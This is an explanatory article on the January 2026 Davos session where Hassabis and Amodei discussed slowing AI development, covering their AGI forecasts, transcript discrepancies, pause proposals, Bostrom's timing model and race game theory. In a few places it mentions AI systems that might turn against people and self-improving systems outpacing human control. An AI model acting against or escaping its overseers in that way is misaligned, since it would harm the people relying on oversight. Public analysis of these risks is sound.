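# Hassabis and Amodei on slowing AI development, Davos, January 2026

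## The Davos session and what was said there

On 20 January 2026, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, held a half-hour session titled "The Day After AGI" at the World Economic Forum's annual meeting in Davos, Switzerland. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do all the cognitive work humans can, and both companies are trying to build it. Hassabis said that a slightly slower pace of development might be good, and Amodei said that he preferred Hassabis's longer forecast to his own. Neither offered to slow down. Hassabis said that a slower pace would take coordination, and Amodei said that rivals abroad were building the same technology about as fast and that an agreement with them would be very hard to enforce.

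Those few sentences contain the claims that slower development would be better, that no company can slow down by itself, that nobody could enforce an agreement with China, and that the United States could gain time by withholding advanced chips from China. A person can accept some of these claims and reject others, so it matters exactly what each man said and what he was responding to.

### The speakers and their companies

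Hassabis trained as a neuroscientist and co-founded DeepMind about fifteen years before the session. Google later bought the company, which now develops the Gemini models. Its best-known earlier systems are AlphaGo, which beat one of the world's leading Go players in 2016, and AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures and earned Hassabis a share of a Nobel Prize. Amodei worked at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, before he co-founded Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and is known for its AI safety research. Google is a major investor in Anthropic as well as a competitor.

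Both companies are frontier developers, meaning they build the most capable current AI models. This takes a great deal of compute, the computing power used to train and run the models. Amodei told the audience that more compute had made Anthropic's models more capable, and that more capable models had brought in more revenue, with exponential growth at each step. By Amodei's figures, revenue grew from nothing to $100 million in 2023, to $1 billion in 2024 and to $10 billion in 2025. On this account, Anthropic sells capability, and slowing down would cost it revenue.

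Zanny Minton Beddoes, editor-in-chief of *The Economist*, moderated the session. She had interviewed Hassabis and Amodei in Paris in February 2025, around the time of an international AI summit there, and the two men had not shared a stage since. Gee (2026) published transcripts of both conversations together in *Letters #314/315*, and the earlier one helps explain much of what they said at Davos. In Paris, Hassabis had already said he knew of no comparable case where the people leading a field were also the ones urging caution.

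### The two forecasts

Hassabis and Amodei discussed slowing down in terms of each other's forecasts, which both had set out in Paris. Amodei described a model that could do anything a human can do remotely, at the level of a Nobel laureate in many fields, on tasks lasting anywhere from minutes to months. He guessed it would arrive in 2026 or 2027. Hassabis defined AGI as a system that can exhibit all the cognitive capabilities humans have, and gave it an even chance of arriving within five years, so perhaps by the end of the decade. He said such a system should be able to come up with general relativity from the information Einstein had, or invent a game as beautiful as Go, which is much harder than playing Go well.

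Minton Beddoes began the Davos session by reading these predictions back and asking whether they still stood. Amodei thought his would not turn out to be "that far off". His reasoning rests on closing the loop, the speakers' term for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research and coding that produce the next AI systems without a human in the process. Companies first build models that are good at coding and AI research. Those models help make the next generation, which does the same work better, so development speeds up with each generation. Amodei said that some engineers at Anthropic had stopped writing code and now edited what the model wrote. He thought models might be six to twelve months away from doing most or all of a software engineer's job from start to finish.

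Amodei was less sure how fast the loop would close after that, because AI cannot speed up some parts of it, such as chip manufacturing and training runs. He could easily imagine it taking a few years but found it very hard to imagine it taking longer. Later, when discussing jobs, he gave a shorter estimate, saying AI would be better than humans at everything in "maybe one to two years, maybe a little longer than that". Press reports dropped some of his hedges. Kahn (2026) wrote in *AI luminaries at Davos clash over how close human-level intelligence really is* that Amodei said models would replace the work of all software developers within a year, but in the transcripts he said "might" and "most, maybe all".

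In Paris, Amodei had also proposed a test of his own timeline. If AI was making AI development 50% or 100% more productive by the end of 2025, he would consider his timeline on track. If the gain was much smaller, he would shift towards Hassabis's view. Nobody at Davos mentioned the test. Reports of engineers who no longer write code are suggestive evidence, but they don't measure the productivity gain, because a team can have a model write all its code and still produce new models only a little faster if chips, training runs or research ideas hold it back.

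For Hassabis and Amodei, "closing the loop" meant AI that builds AI, and Amodei's whole forecast depends on it. The World Economic Forum released the recording as an episode of its podcast, *Radio Davos*, with an introduction that can mislead listeners about the phrase. In it, Benjamin Larsen, an AI safety lead at the Forum, explains the phrase as the step from systems that only produce outputs to systems that act, observe the results and adjust. That is a fair description of an AI agent, but it is broader and less consequential than what Hassabis and Amodei meant.

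Hassabis said that his timeline had not changed since the year before. He agreed that progress in coding had been remarkable, and thought it easier to see how AI would automate coding and mathematics, partly because their output can be checked. In the natural sciences, checking a prediction, such as how a compound will behave, often requires an experiment, which takes time. He also thought that current systems could work on existing problems but could not yet come up with the question or hypothesis in the first place, and that they might need "one or two missing ingredients" to do so. He considered it still unknown whether the loop could close with no human in it, and thought that closing it in the messier fields might take AGI itself.

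At Davos, Hassabis gave his AGI forecast in two forms: a 50% chance by the end of the decade, and "five to 10 years". He repeated the range the next day and called it the "good news", according to Axios' *DeepMind CEO "surprised" OpenAI moved so fast on ads* (2026). The range is less precise and leans later. The end of the decade was just under five years away, so a 50% chance by then puts half of the probability before the range begins. When Amodei said at Davos that he wished for Hassabis's timeline, he meant the range.

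Part of the gap between the forecasts comes from the definitions. Amodei's Paris definition covers work a person can do remotely. Hassabis told the Davos audience that he counts "physical AI, robotics working" as part of AGI, which makes self-improvement depend on hardware and may limit its speed. At another talk that week, which Kahn also reports, he stressed that he meant all human cognitive capabilities, including the creativity of the best scientists and artists, and said that today's systems were "nowhere near" that. A system could therefore meet Amodei's definition in 2027 without meeting Hassabis's. The two men also disagree about the speed of progress, but slowing down "to Demis's timeline" would not simply mean delaying one agreed event.

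### Date and transcripts

The session took place on 20 January 2026, from 13:30 to 14:00 local time. *The Day After AGI* (2026), a record of the session on the digital policy website Digital Watch, gives that date and a time of 12:30 to 13:00, which is in UTC according to the site's *World Economic Forum Annual Meeting 2026 at Davos* (2026). Some accounts give 22 January, which also fell within the meeting of 19 to 23 January. However, a Reuters photograph of the two men on stage, published with Mathur's *Safety vs speed* (2026) in the *Hindustan Times*, has a caption dating it to the 20th. The host of the Forum's podcast says only that the conversation took place a few weeks earlier. Bloomberg Government's *Tech Chiefs at Davos Highlight AI's Power as a Geopolitical Tool* (2026), published on the evening of the 20th, is weaker evidence for that date. It mentions Amodei's comparison of AI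 chips to nuclear weapons, which he made in the session, but he may also have made it at Bloomberg's own venue, which he visited the same day.

Digital Watch, Gee and the Forum each provide a transcript. The Forum made its transcript with speech recognition software and warns that it may contain errors. Gee's appears lightly edited, with the hesitations removed. The three agree on the substance, but each includes small pieces that the others lack, and a few of these matter in the passages about slowing down.

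### The exchange

Hassabis brought up a slower pace unprompted, when Minton Beddoes asked how large the risk was of a popular backlash against AI that would push governments into doing "stupid things". She had in mind the globalisation of the 1990s, when some people lost their jobs, governments did too little for them, and a political reaction followed later. Hassabis thought the risk was real and people's fears reasonable. He said the industry was putting too little of its effort into things like AlphaFold that are plainly good for the world, and that it should demonstrate such benefits, not only talk about them.

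He then turned to competition between the companies and, above all, between the United States and China. He wanted some international understanding, for instance on minimum safety standards for releasing AI systems, and called it "vitally needed" because the technology would cross every border. If that could happen, he said, "maybe" there would be some good in "a bit of a slightly slower pace" than the two of them were predicting, "even my timelines", to "get this right societally". He added that this would require some coordination, and in Digital Watch's transcript he continues, "that is hard".

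Hassabis hedged the wish with "maybe", "a bit of" and "slightly" in a single clause. But it goes further than that wording suggests, because he already had the longer forecast of the two and was saying that even five to ten years might be faster than society could manage. He had expressed a similar thought before travelling to Davos, when he talked to a reporter about shortages of components such as high-bandwidth memory, which were limiting how quickly AI could scale up. Semafor's *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress* quotes him as saying "it may be a good thing that it's not as fast".

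Amodei replied, "I prefer your timelines." According to Digital Watch, Hassabis responded that it would be "better for many reasons", and Amodei finished with "That I'll concede." The Forum's version leaves out Hassabis's interjection and runs Amodei's two remarks together. In both versions, Amodei had so far expressed a preference between two forecasts of when AGI will arrive, but had not proposed doing anything to delay it.

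On geopolitics, Minton Beddoes described the American approach as going as fast as possible while selling chips to China. She said an international research body for AI modelled on CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, was "a million years from where we are". (She put the idea to Amodei, but it was Hassabis who had hoped, in Paris, for a "CERN for AGI" to carry out the last few steps.) Amodei answered that Anthropic was just one company working in the environment it had, and that his policy advice had not changed. He said that not selling chips to China was one of the biggest things the United States could do to gain time.

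He then said that Hassabis might simply be right about the dates, in which case there would be more time anyway. But if Amodei was right and the work needed only another year or two, he asked, "Why can't we slow down to Demis's timeline?"

"Well, you could just slow down," said Minton Beddoes.

Amodei said no, because "we have geopolitical adversaries building the same technology at a similar pace" and it is "very hard to have an enforceable agreement" under which both sides slow down. If the United States stopped selling the chips, he said, the contest would be "between me and Demis, which I'm very confident that we can work out", rather than between two countries. Gee's transcript omits Minton Beddoes's interruption, which makes Amodei seem to ask a question and answer it himself. With her line restored, he is turning down a suggestion that his company slow down on its own.

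He had described the same dilemma more personally in Paris, where he said that almost every decision felt "balanced on the edge of a knife". He said authoritarian countries could win if his company built too slowly, and the dangers of the technology itself could prevail if it built too fast. Either way, he would feel that it was his fault.

Both men returned to the subject of speed when the conversation turned to whether AI systems might turn against people. Amodei said that people could address this risk together, but that something could go wrong "if we're all racing and we go so fast that there's no guardrails". Hassabis called the technical side of safety "a very tractable problem if we have the time and space", but was less certain that they would have either. He said that if separate projects were racing one another, it would be much harder to be sure that the systems were safe.

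Near the end of the session, Minton Beddoes asked what would have changed by the time the three of them met again. Amodei said the thing to watch was AI systems building AI systems, because how that went would determine whether AGI was a few more years away or whether the world had "wonders and a great emergency" in front of it. Hassabis agreed, and named other research that would matter if self-improvement was not enough by itself, such as world models, which are AI systems that represent how the physical world behaves, and continual learning, the ability to keep learning after training ends. Minton Beddoes suggested that perhaps "we should all be hoping that it does take you a little bit longer". One of the two men replied, "I would prefer that. I think that would be better for the world." She answered, "Well, you guys could do something about that."

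Hassabis raised the idea of a slowdown himself, with hedges and a condition. Minton Beddoes never asked either man whether he would welcome one. Amodei preferred a later date, asked aloud why the industry could not aim for one, and gave his reason why it could not. The assent at the end came in reply to a remark about what everyone should hope for. The preference for more time is still not in doubt, since Amodei also said "I wish we had five to 10 years", but nobody on the stage offered to create that time.

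Journalists gave different accounts of the session. Mathur reports "divergent views" on timelines and on whether the pace needs to slow at all. In the transcripts, the two men differ on timelines but hardly at all on whether a slower pace would be desirable. *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world's too busy to help*, an article in the weekly AI newsletter Transformer, reports that they agreed and asks who could help them act on it. That is much closer to the transcripts, but the article presents the agreement by placing two quotations side by side. It quotes Hassabis on a slightly slower pace, then says Amodei "agreed" in the words "I would prefer that. I think that would be better for the world." On stage, those words came at the very end, after exchanges on chips, safety and why nobody has found alien life, and it is doubtful that Amodei spoke them.

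### Who spoke the closing words

All three transcripts attribute the remark that more time "would be better for the world" to Hassabis, but Transformer attributes it to Amodei. Digital Watch's written report also names Amodei, contradicting the transcript published below it. The report is unreliable on chip sales too. It says both leaders advocated limits, but in the transcript only Amodei mentions chip sales.

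The order of the conversation also suggests that Hassabis was the speaker. He had just finished speaking when Minton Beddoes made her remark, and she seems to have aimed it at him first, hoping that it would take "you" a little longer "and indeed everybody else". If Transformer made a mistake, it is an understandable one, because Amodei had earlier used the word "prefer" about the same thing. However, software that separates speakers does badly when people talk quickly and over each other, as they did in the last seconds of this session. If all three transcripts began as machine output, they are weaker evidence than three independent witnesses would be. They do not look like copies of one another, since Gee's has Hassabis saying "Very much, yes" where the other two have nothing, and only Digital Watch's has the extra words about coordination being hard. Only the video could settle the question,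 and the written record leaves the attribution open but favours Hassabis.

If the words are Hassabis's, every transcript still has Amodei saying "I prefer your timelines" and wishing for five to ten years. Those remarks show that he would personally like a later arrival, but not that he thought it would be better for the world.

### Hassabis's answer on a pause

Emily Chang of Bloomberg asked Hassabis directly about stopping in a separate one-to-one interview at Bloomberg House, the company's venue in Davos. Stellar Moments' *Hassabis on an AI Shift Bigger Than the Industrial Age* (2026), a written summary of the interview, dates it to 20 January, the day of his session with Amodei. Bloomberg Government's report from that evening supports the date, because it mentions his view that China was only months behind the United States, which he also gave Chang. Transformer quotes his answer on stopping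 but wrongly places it on "another panel".

Chang said that some people wanted a pause so that regulation could catch up and society could adjust. She then asked Hassabis whether he would advocate one "if you knew that every other company would pause, if every country would pause." He replied, "I think so."

Her question assumed that all companies and countries would take part in a pause and that Hassabis knew they would, so the enforcement problem Amodei had raised did not apply. A pause, meaning a temporary stop to work on more capable models, is also a larger step than the slightly slower pace Hassabis had suggested on stage. After his three words of assent, he described the plan he had hoped for since he started DeepMind, rather than a halt. As AGI drew near, the best scientists in the world would come together and take the final steps jointly and carefully, with philosophers, economists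 and social scientists involved. He said this would need more than one company, one country or even the West as a whole, and that the rest of the world would have to agree to at least some minimum standards. If governments could not manage it in time, he hoped the leading laboratories would cooperate directly on safety and security, as he said Google DeepMind and Anthropic already did.

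## What the two CEOs said they would welcome, and their reasons

Reports from Davos used "slowing down" for four different things, and somebody there spoke in favour of each that week. AI may progress more slowly than someone forecast, without anyone deciding that it should. Developers or governments may choose a slowdown, in which capabilities keep growing but less quickly than they otherwise would, or a pause, in which work on more capable models stops for a time. Or they may leave development alone and bring existing AI into workplaces more gradually.

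### Forecasts, slowdowns, pauses and rollout

Most of what Amodei said was about the forecast, including his wish for five to ten years. The closing remark about what would be better for the world was also about the forecast, whichever of the two men made it.

Hassabis's remark to Semafor about memory shortages also concerned a slowdown that nobody had chosen. He said companies' growing reluctance to publish their research was slowing progress too. He expected the shortage to shift ("it'll probably be something else tomorrow") and welcomed the slower pace because people had so much to think through before AGI, from commercial questions to philosophical ones. A shortage slows many developers at once without any agreement between them, but nobody can aim it at the riskiest work or decide when it ends, and Google was planning a huge expansion of its data centres at the time. Secrecy may also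 slow progress less than Hassabis thinks. People at leading laboratories mostly told Semafor's reporter that it made no difference, because staff move between companies so quickly.

The "slightly slower pace" Hassabis described on stage was a deliberate slowdown, since it would require coordination, unlike one caused by a shortage. Amodei also meant a deliberate slowdown when he asked about slowing to Hassabis's timeline, though he ruled it out.

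Only Hassabis talked about a pause, and only in his interview with Chang. In 2023 he had refused to sign an open letter calling for a six-month pause on giant AI experiments. In *The Infinity Machine*, a book about Hassabis, Mallaby (2026) quotes him explaining that only the signatories would have stopped and asking who would have monitored a pause. Chang asked about a pause that everyone would join, which removed much of that objection. Hassabis's other objection, that computing power would build up while model development stopped, still applied.

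The suggestion of a slower rollout came from Jamie Dimon, who runs JPMorgan Chase, the largest US bank, and whom Minton Beddoes also interviewed. According to Computer Weekly's *JPMorgan CEO urges slowdown of AI roll-out to ‘save society’*, Dimon said that AI "may go too fast for society" and gave the example of two million American truck drivers. If driverless trucks replaced them all at once, he said, people earning $150,000 a year might earn $25,000 in their next job, and there would be civil unrest. He wanted companies to phase the change in and governments to help with retraining, relocation and income support.

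Dimon's support for a government ban on layoffs was more conditional than some headlines suggest. CNN (2026) reports that when Minton Beddoes asked him whether he wanted governments to forbid layoffs at his bank, he said "We would agree," then added "if we have to do that to save society". He said he would rather see local incentives for companies to retrain people and slow the cuts, but he also thought JPMorgan would lose to competitors if it did not move faster with AI. Fore (2026), in *JPMorgan CEO Jamie Dimon says he welcomes government ban on mass-firing people*, also quotes him as saying of AI, "You're not going to slow it down."

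A slower rollout of AI would give truck drivers time to find other work. It would do little about dangers that arise inside an AI company, where staff use the newest models to build the next ones. It might even speed up that work by freeing computing power, which Hassabis told Semafor companies have to divide between serving customers and training new models. A slowdown in development could reduce those dangers but would do less to protect jobs, since employers could keep replacing people with existing models.

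Even without a deliberate slowdown, there is some delay between invention and rollout. Amodei expected AI to be better than humans at everything in perhaps one to two years, but estimated that losing half of entry-level white-collar jobs would take one to five. He attributed the difference to the time it takes to replace workers and to the labour market's ability to adapt, which he feared AI would eventually overwhelm.

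### How much slower

When Amodei asked about slowing "to Demis's timeline", he assumed that the work could take one to two years and compared that with five to ten. The delay would be between three years (from two to five) and nine years (from one to ten), or six years using the midpoints of the two ranges. If the amount of work remaining is the same, the average pace would have to fall by 60% to 90%.

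Hassabis was talking about a much smaller slowdown. He gave no figure for "slightly", but if he meant 10% slower, his estimate of five to ten years would grow by only about seven to thirteen months.

Amodei's version is closer to what some of the strongest advocates of delay want. The AI Futures Project, the nonprofit that wrote *AI 2027*, presents its scenario *AI 2040* as a recommendation, not a prediction. In it, the American and Chinese governments act to delay superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, from 2030 to 2040. Thomas Larsen, one of the writers, wants the change to take "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year", according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Taken literally, Amodei was asking about a delay that could be almost as long. But if Hassabis's forecast is correct, nobody would have to slow down to reach the same date.

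### Wishes, conditional promises and commitments

Someone who wishes for a slower pace says only what they would like to happen. Someone who makes a conditional promise says what they will do if others do the same. Someone who makes a commitment goes further and says they will act by a date or at a point that outsiders can check.

In their joint session, Hassabis and Amodei said they would like AI development to go more slowly, but neither promised to slow down. Amodei came closest when he said he was confident that he and Hassabis could "work out" the competition between them if the United States stopped selling chips to China. He did not say that the two companies would slow down as a result, and Hassabis did not take up the point.

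Hassabis's answer to Chang came closer to a commitment because her question contained a condition. However, he agreed only that he would advocate a pause, not that Google DeepMind would stop. To commit to stopping, he would have had to say what his company would stop doing, which others had to join, and how they would check on one another. AI safety advocates applauded him online, but *Which AI Titan should you root for?*, an article in the Nonzero newsletter that week, called his answer "a pretty easy thing to say", since nobody expected the other companies to agree soon. It still took his wish for cooperation seriously because he had held it for so long.

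### How close the risks are

The two CEOs' remarks contain most of an argument for slowing AI development, though neither man set it all out. The full argument depends on four claims, all of them disputed: serious risks are close; making AI safe and adjusting society to it both take time; people would use extra time well; and the benefits of that time would outweigh the losses from delay.

In the session, Amodei said that over the next few years people would have to control autonomous systems smarter than any human, stop individuals from using AI for bioterrorism and stop authoritarian states from misusing it. They would also have to deal with lost jobs and with problems nobody had thought of. Hassabis expected AGI later than Amodei did, but said that even five to ten years "isn't a lot of time".

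Yann LeCun disputed the assumption behind both forecasts. LeCun won the Turing Award, computer science's highest prize, for his work on neural networks, and had recently left Meta to found Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs. At another Davos event, Kahn reports, he said that large language models, the kind of AI behind Gemini and Claude, would never reach human-level intelligence. He argued that they had done well "because language is easy". They could pass the bar exam and write code, he said, but could not cope with the physical world, which was why nobody had a domestic robot or a fully self-driving car. He thought they lacked a world model to predict the consequences of actions. If he is right, a slowdown aimed at language models may respond to a danger that is not near.

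But LeCun objects mainly to the method. His own company is trying to build world models, which he called "the next AI revolution", and Hassabis also called them a promising line of research. Human-level AI could come from world models instead. Robots and cars are also weak evidence about coding and AI research, on which Amodei's forecast depends. LeCun said he could not imagine building agentic systems without the ability to predict consequences, but programmers were already using agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code.

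AI can also be dangerous before it reaches human level. Nonzero noted that OpenAI had just warned that its newest coding agent could give cyberattackers new power, and that Anthropic had said its latest models might help people make biological weapons. These risks do not depend on the shortest forecasts for AGI, which LeCun gives a reason to doubt.

### What more time would do for safety

Hassabis was sure that people could solve the technical side of safety if they had "the time and the focus and all the best minds collaborating on it". A slowdown would give them more time, but the best minds would still not be collaborating if the companies kept working separately and in secret.

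Hassabis gave a social reason for wanting a slightly slower pace. In the World Economic Forum transcript, he says he is constantly surprised that more economists are not studying what happens after AGI arrives. He thought people might find fair ways to share the new wealth, though he was unsure that the right institutions existed. He thought it would be harder to work out how people would find meaning and purpose without their jobs.

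One objection to slowing down now is that a year's delay would improve safety more if it came after AGI exists but before anyone releases it widely. Bostrom (2026) makes this argument in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* and sums up his approach as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Bostrom, a philosopher who has written about AI risk for decades, argues that before AGI exists, safety researchers have to study weaker systems and guess which of their methods will carry over. Once it exists, they can test the real system and use its help. He expects very rapid safety progress for weeks or months at that stage, fast progress for about another year, and diminishing returns after that.

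Bostrom assumes this burst of progress in his model and has not measured it. If he is right, the burst supports Hassabis's old plan to take the final steps jointly and carefully more than it supports a slower pace today. But a late pause would come when the leading company had most to gain by carrying on, and Bostrom estimates any current lead at a few months. If AI is building its own successors by then, as Amodei expects, there may be little time to negotiate. Slower progress beforehand would give companies and governments longer to arrange the pause.

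### Whether people would use the time well

Institutions might not use extra years well. Globalisation happened over decades, yet Dimon agreed with Minton Beddoes that Trade Adjustment Assistance, the American programme for workers who lost jobs or pay to offshoring, had been "incredibly poorly done".

The Internet Governance Project, a group that studies internet policy, doubts that rival states would build the institutions a slowdown needs. It was responding to a statement of 4 June 2026 in which Anthropic said that slowing AI down, if possible, "would likely be a good thing", and promised research on the systems a credible slowdown would require. The group had once promoted a neutral international body to identify who was behind cyberattacks. It learned from this that getting governments to commit to such a body was harder than knowing what to build, especially if they had to share data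 or give up an advantage.

Advocates of delay can reply by explaining how the time would be used. Daniel Kokotajlo, another *AI 2040* writer, told Axios that companies should disclose "everything but the model weights", the learned numbers that make up a model, so that outsiders could check their safety work. That would make the extra years more useful, but someone would still have to make the companies do it. Hassabis gave a different reason for hope, telling Axios that as AI agents became more autonomous, more of the world would see the need to act. If he is right, people prepare partly in response to what they have seen AI do, which favours a slowdown over a pause because new systems would still appear.

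Extra time could also make later progress more abrupt, a problem researchers call an overhang. Chips and data centres continue to improve during a pause on new models, so developers can suddenly train far more powerful systems when it ends. Hassabis gave Mallaby the example of a ten-year moratorium, after which a programming prodigy in a garage would have a home computer as powerful as a data centre. By then, "random actors" would have replaced a few leading companies that all knew one another. Bostrom adds that algorithms could also improve during a pause, and that people would have missed the chance to get used to weaker AI.

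How serious this is depends on what the pause covers. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a halt led by the United States and China that would limit the scale of AI training, track AI chips and restrict dangerous research. Chips might still accumulate under such an agreement, but governments would know where they were and could raise the limits gradually. This would require far more intrusive control than a simple halt to training. A slowdown leaves a smaller overhang than a pause, because developers keep using much of the new hardware as it arrives. A memory shortage like the one Hassabis described to Semafor leaves hardly any spare hardware, because developers are already short of it.

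### The cost of delay

Both CEOs expect AI to cure diseases. Amodei mentioned cancer and tropical diseases in the session, and Hassabis has a spin-out company, Isomorphic, that works on cures. If they are right, some people whom AI could have saved would die during a delay. On stage, neither man weighed these deaths against the benefits of slowing down.

Bostrom points out that 170,000 people die every day, about 62 million a year. Over the three to nine years in Amodei's question, that comes to between 190 and 560 million people. This is an upper limit on the lives at stake, since even a very capable AI could not prevent every death from its first day.

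He begins by comparing superintelligence now with no superintelligence ever. He assumes that people alive today have 40 years left on average, and that success would keep everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, giving them a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If *x* is the chance that launching superintelligence kills everyone, launching it raises life expectancy whenever (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which is true for any *x* below about 97%.

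Hassabis and Amodei were discussing when to build AGI, not whether to, and Bostrom also has a model for timing. In this model, people die at a rate of *m*₀ = 1/40 (2.5%) a year before superintelligence and *m*₁ = 1/1,400 a year after a successful launch. Safety work during the wait reduces the risk of catastrophe at a rate *r*. Waiting is worthwhile until the remaining risk falls to (*m*₀ − *m*₁)/(*m*₀ + *r*). After that, the deaths during another year's wait outweigh the extra safety.

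If safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, *r* is about 0.105, and the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to about 19%. If the risk starts below that, it is best not to wait. A one-year delay, roughly what "slightly slower" might mean, is best if the risk starts at about 21%, a three-year delay if it starts at about 26%, and a nine-year delay if it starts at about 48%. So even this calculation, which counts every death during the delay, can justify the delay Amodei described, but only for someone who thinks the danger is very high. Bostrom's more elaborate versions change these figures, but mostly still give delays of a few years or less.

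Haggstrom, a mathematician who writes about AI risk, objects in *Full speed ahead!* that the calculation counts only people alive today and ignores whether they consent to the gamble. He wants a solid majority of the world's population to agree before anyone builds superintelligence. He thinks most people would refuse a thousand-year life if it came with even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe, though he offers no survey to support this.

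The objection about future people is stronger, and Bostrom accepts that he has left them out of his analysis. He cites his own earlier work, which found that very long delays can be worthwhile for the sake of future generations if they make extinction less likely. Extinction would prevent all those lives, while a delay of a few years would do future people little harm. Anyone who gives future people much weight should therefore accept a longer wait than Bostrom's analysis suggests.

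A slower pace would also give people time to use the AI they already have. Hassabis said that developers were too busy building new models to explore everything that current ones could do. Kahn reports an estimate by Cognizant, an IT company, that existing AI could unlock about $4.5 trillion in American labour productivity if businesses used it properly. Cognizant has an interest in a high estimate, but it and Hassabis agree that much of the benefit of today's models is still unused. Making better use of these models would not provide the very long lives in Bostrom's calculation, which depend on AI that nobody has built yet.

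## Why neither company would slow down alone

When Minton Beddoes told Amodei that he could just slow down, he refused because of rivals abroad. Most explanations of why AI companies don't slow down begin with the other companies, and Anthropic has used that argument too. It goes like this:

1. If one company slows down, its rivals will continue.
2. The company that slows down will lose customers, staff and influence.
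3. The world will then be no safer than before.
4. So slowing down alone achieves nothing.

### Whether the argument holds

Minton Beddoes was right in the literal sense, because Anthropic could choose to train new models more slowly. When Amodei said "we can't", he must have meant that slowing down would hurt his side a lot and do the world little good.

If one company slowed down, its rivals would presumably continue, at least at first. But Hassabis and Amodei, who lead two of the rival companies, had each just said on the same stage that he would like more time. If both meant it, a slowdown by one company would have given the other one less reason to hurry. OpenAI, Meta and the Chinese developers would still have had to follow, and neither man could speak for them.

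A company that slowed down alone could lose many customers. If Anthropic's revenue kept growing tenfold a year, and a one-month delay in new models held revenue back by a month, revenue at any later date would be about 17% lower than without the delay. A one-week delay would reduce it by about 4%. Even a short delay therefore looks expensive to the company, although these figures are closer to an upper limit because Amodei did not expect such growth to last.

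A company that slowed down might lose people who want to work on the most capable models, but a company that races loses people too, and may lose more. When OpenAI paused some of its work in August 2026, it had recently lost its head of safety systems and its head of ethics, among others. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, argued that even more of its researchers would have left without the pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). In September 2026, Jacob Coxon left Anthropic because he did not want to contribute to what he saw as a race with OpenAI, as Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* reports.

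Anthropic's own case against pausing alone is mostly about influence. In *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, Anthropic said that a single company could pause more easily than a group could, but that the main effect would be to change which company leads (The Irish Times, 2026). It added that the pause could even reduce safety if less cautious developers carried on. Anthropic had also given this worry as a reason for changing its safety policy that February, according to PC Gamer.

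Whether the world would be any safer depends on which company slows down. If the main danger comes from the most advanced system anywhere, a company in second place does not reduce it by slowing down. The leader can delay it until the runner-up catches up, which would take a few months by Bostrom's estimate of current leads. Some dangers also come from a company's own unreleased models, and it can reduce those whatever its rivals do. Slowing down alone may therefore achieve little, though a few months could matter if they came at the right moment.

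### The prisoner's dilemma and the assurance game

Transformer wrote that the two CEOs were trapped in a prisoner's dilemma. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) used the same term in July, when employees of the leading companies cited "intense competitive pressure" in a letter asking for help with a slowdown. In such a dilemma, each company does better by racing, whatever the other does, but both would prefer mutual restraint to a race. The table gives an example, with higher numbers for outcomes a company prefers.

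| | B slows down | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows down** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
| **A races** | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

If B slows down, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by slowing down. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by slowing down. Racing is one point better in both cases, and the same is true for B, so both race and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by both slowing down. A does better by racing however much it trusts B to slow down. If *p* is the chance that B slows down, A can expect 3*p* from slowing down and 4*p* + (1 − *p*) = 3*p* + 1 from racing, which is always one point more.

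Now suppose racing alone is worth only 2. The company still beats its rival, but it may be rushing towards a disaster that would ruin it along with everyone else.

| | B slows down | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows down** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 2 |
| **A races** | A gets 2, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

This is an assurance game. If B slows down, A now does best by slowing down too, but if B races, A still does best by racing. If A thinks B will slow down with probability *p*, it can expect 3*p* from slowing down and 2*p* + (1 − *p*) = *p* + 1 from racing. Slowing down is better when 3*p* > *p* + 1, or *p* > 1/2.

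The threshold depends on *T*, the payoff from racing alone. If the other payoffs stay the same, A should slow down when *p* is greater than 1/(4 − *T*). At *T* = 2.9, A has to be about 91% sure that B will slow down. Once *T* reaches 3, no level of confidence is enough. More rivals also make the condition harder to meet. If A has four rivals and needs all of them to slow down, and they decide independently, each has to be about 84% likely to slow down before it is more likely than not that all four will.

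A CEO in either game could honestly say, "I would stop if everyone did," because each company does better when both slow down (a payoff of 3) than when both race (a payoff of 1). If a company knew that its rival had stopped, it would keep racing in the prisoner's dilemma, for a payoff of 4, but would also stop in the assurance game.

Hassabis's answer to Emily Chang does not show which game the companies are in. He agreed only to advocate a pause, and a company in a prisoner's dilemma has good reason to do that, because it gains if its rivals listen. The press descriptions would also be true in either game. Transformer wrote that each CEO would prefer to slow down but would not do it alone, and Axios wrote that a company slowing down alone risked defeat.

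The two games need different remedies. In the prisoner's dilemma, companies need enforcement. A penalty of more than one point for racing would make slowing down the better choice whatever the other company did, but somebody would have to detect the racing and impose the penalty. In the assurance game, companies need confidence in one another. They could build it by saying what they plan to do, letting others check, and starting with small steps. Once they were confident enough, neither would gain by cheating.

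Even talking may be difficult, because antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors. Felstead (2026) warns that it might prevent American companies from coordinating a pause.

At Davos, Amodei seemed to treat his rivalries with China and with Hassabis as different strategic problems. He wanted an enforceable agreement with China, which is the remedy for a prisoner's dilemma. He was confident that he and Hassabis could work things out, which makes more sense if both would hold back once each trusted the other.

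### A model of the race

The two tables leave out how far ahead each company is and how many others are competing. *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) included both in one of the first formal models of an AI race, in which *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

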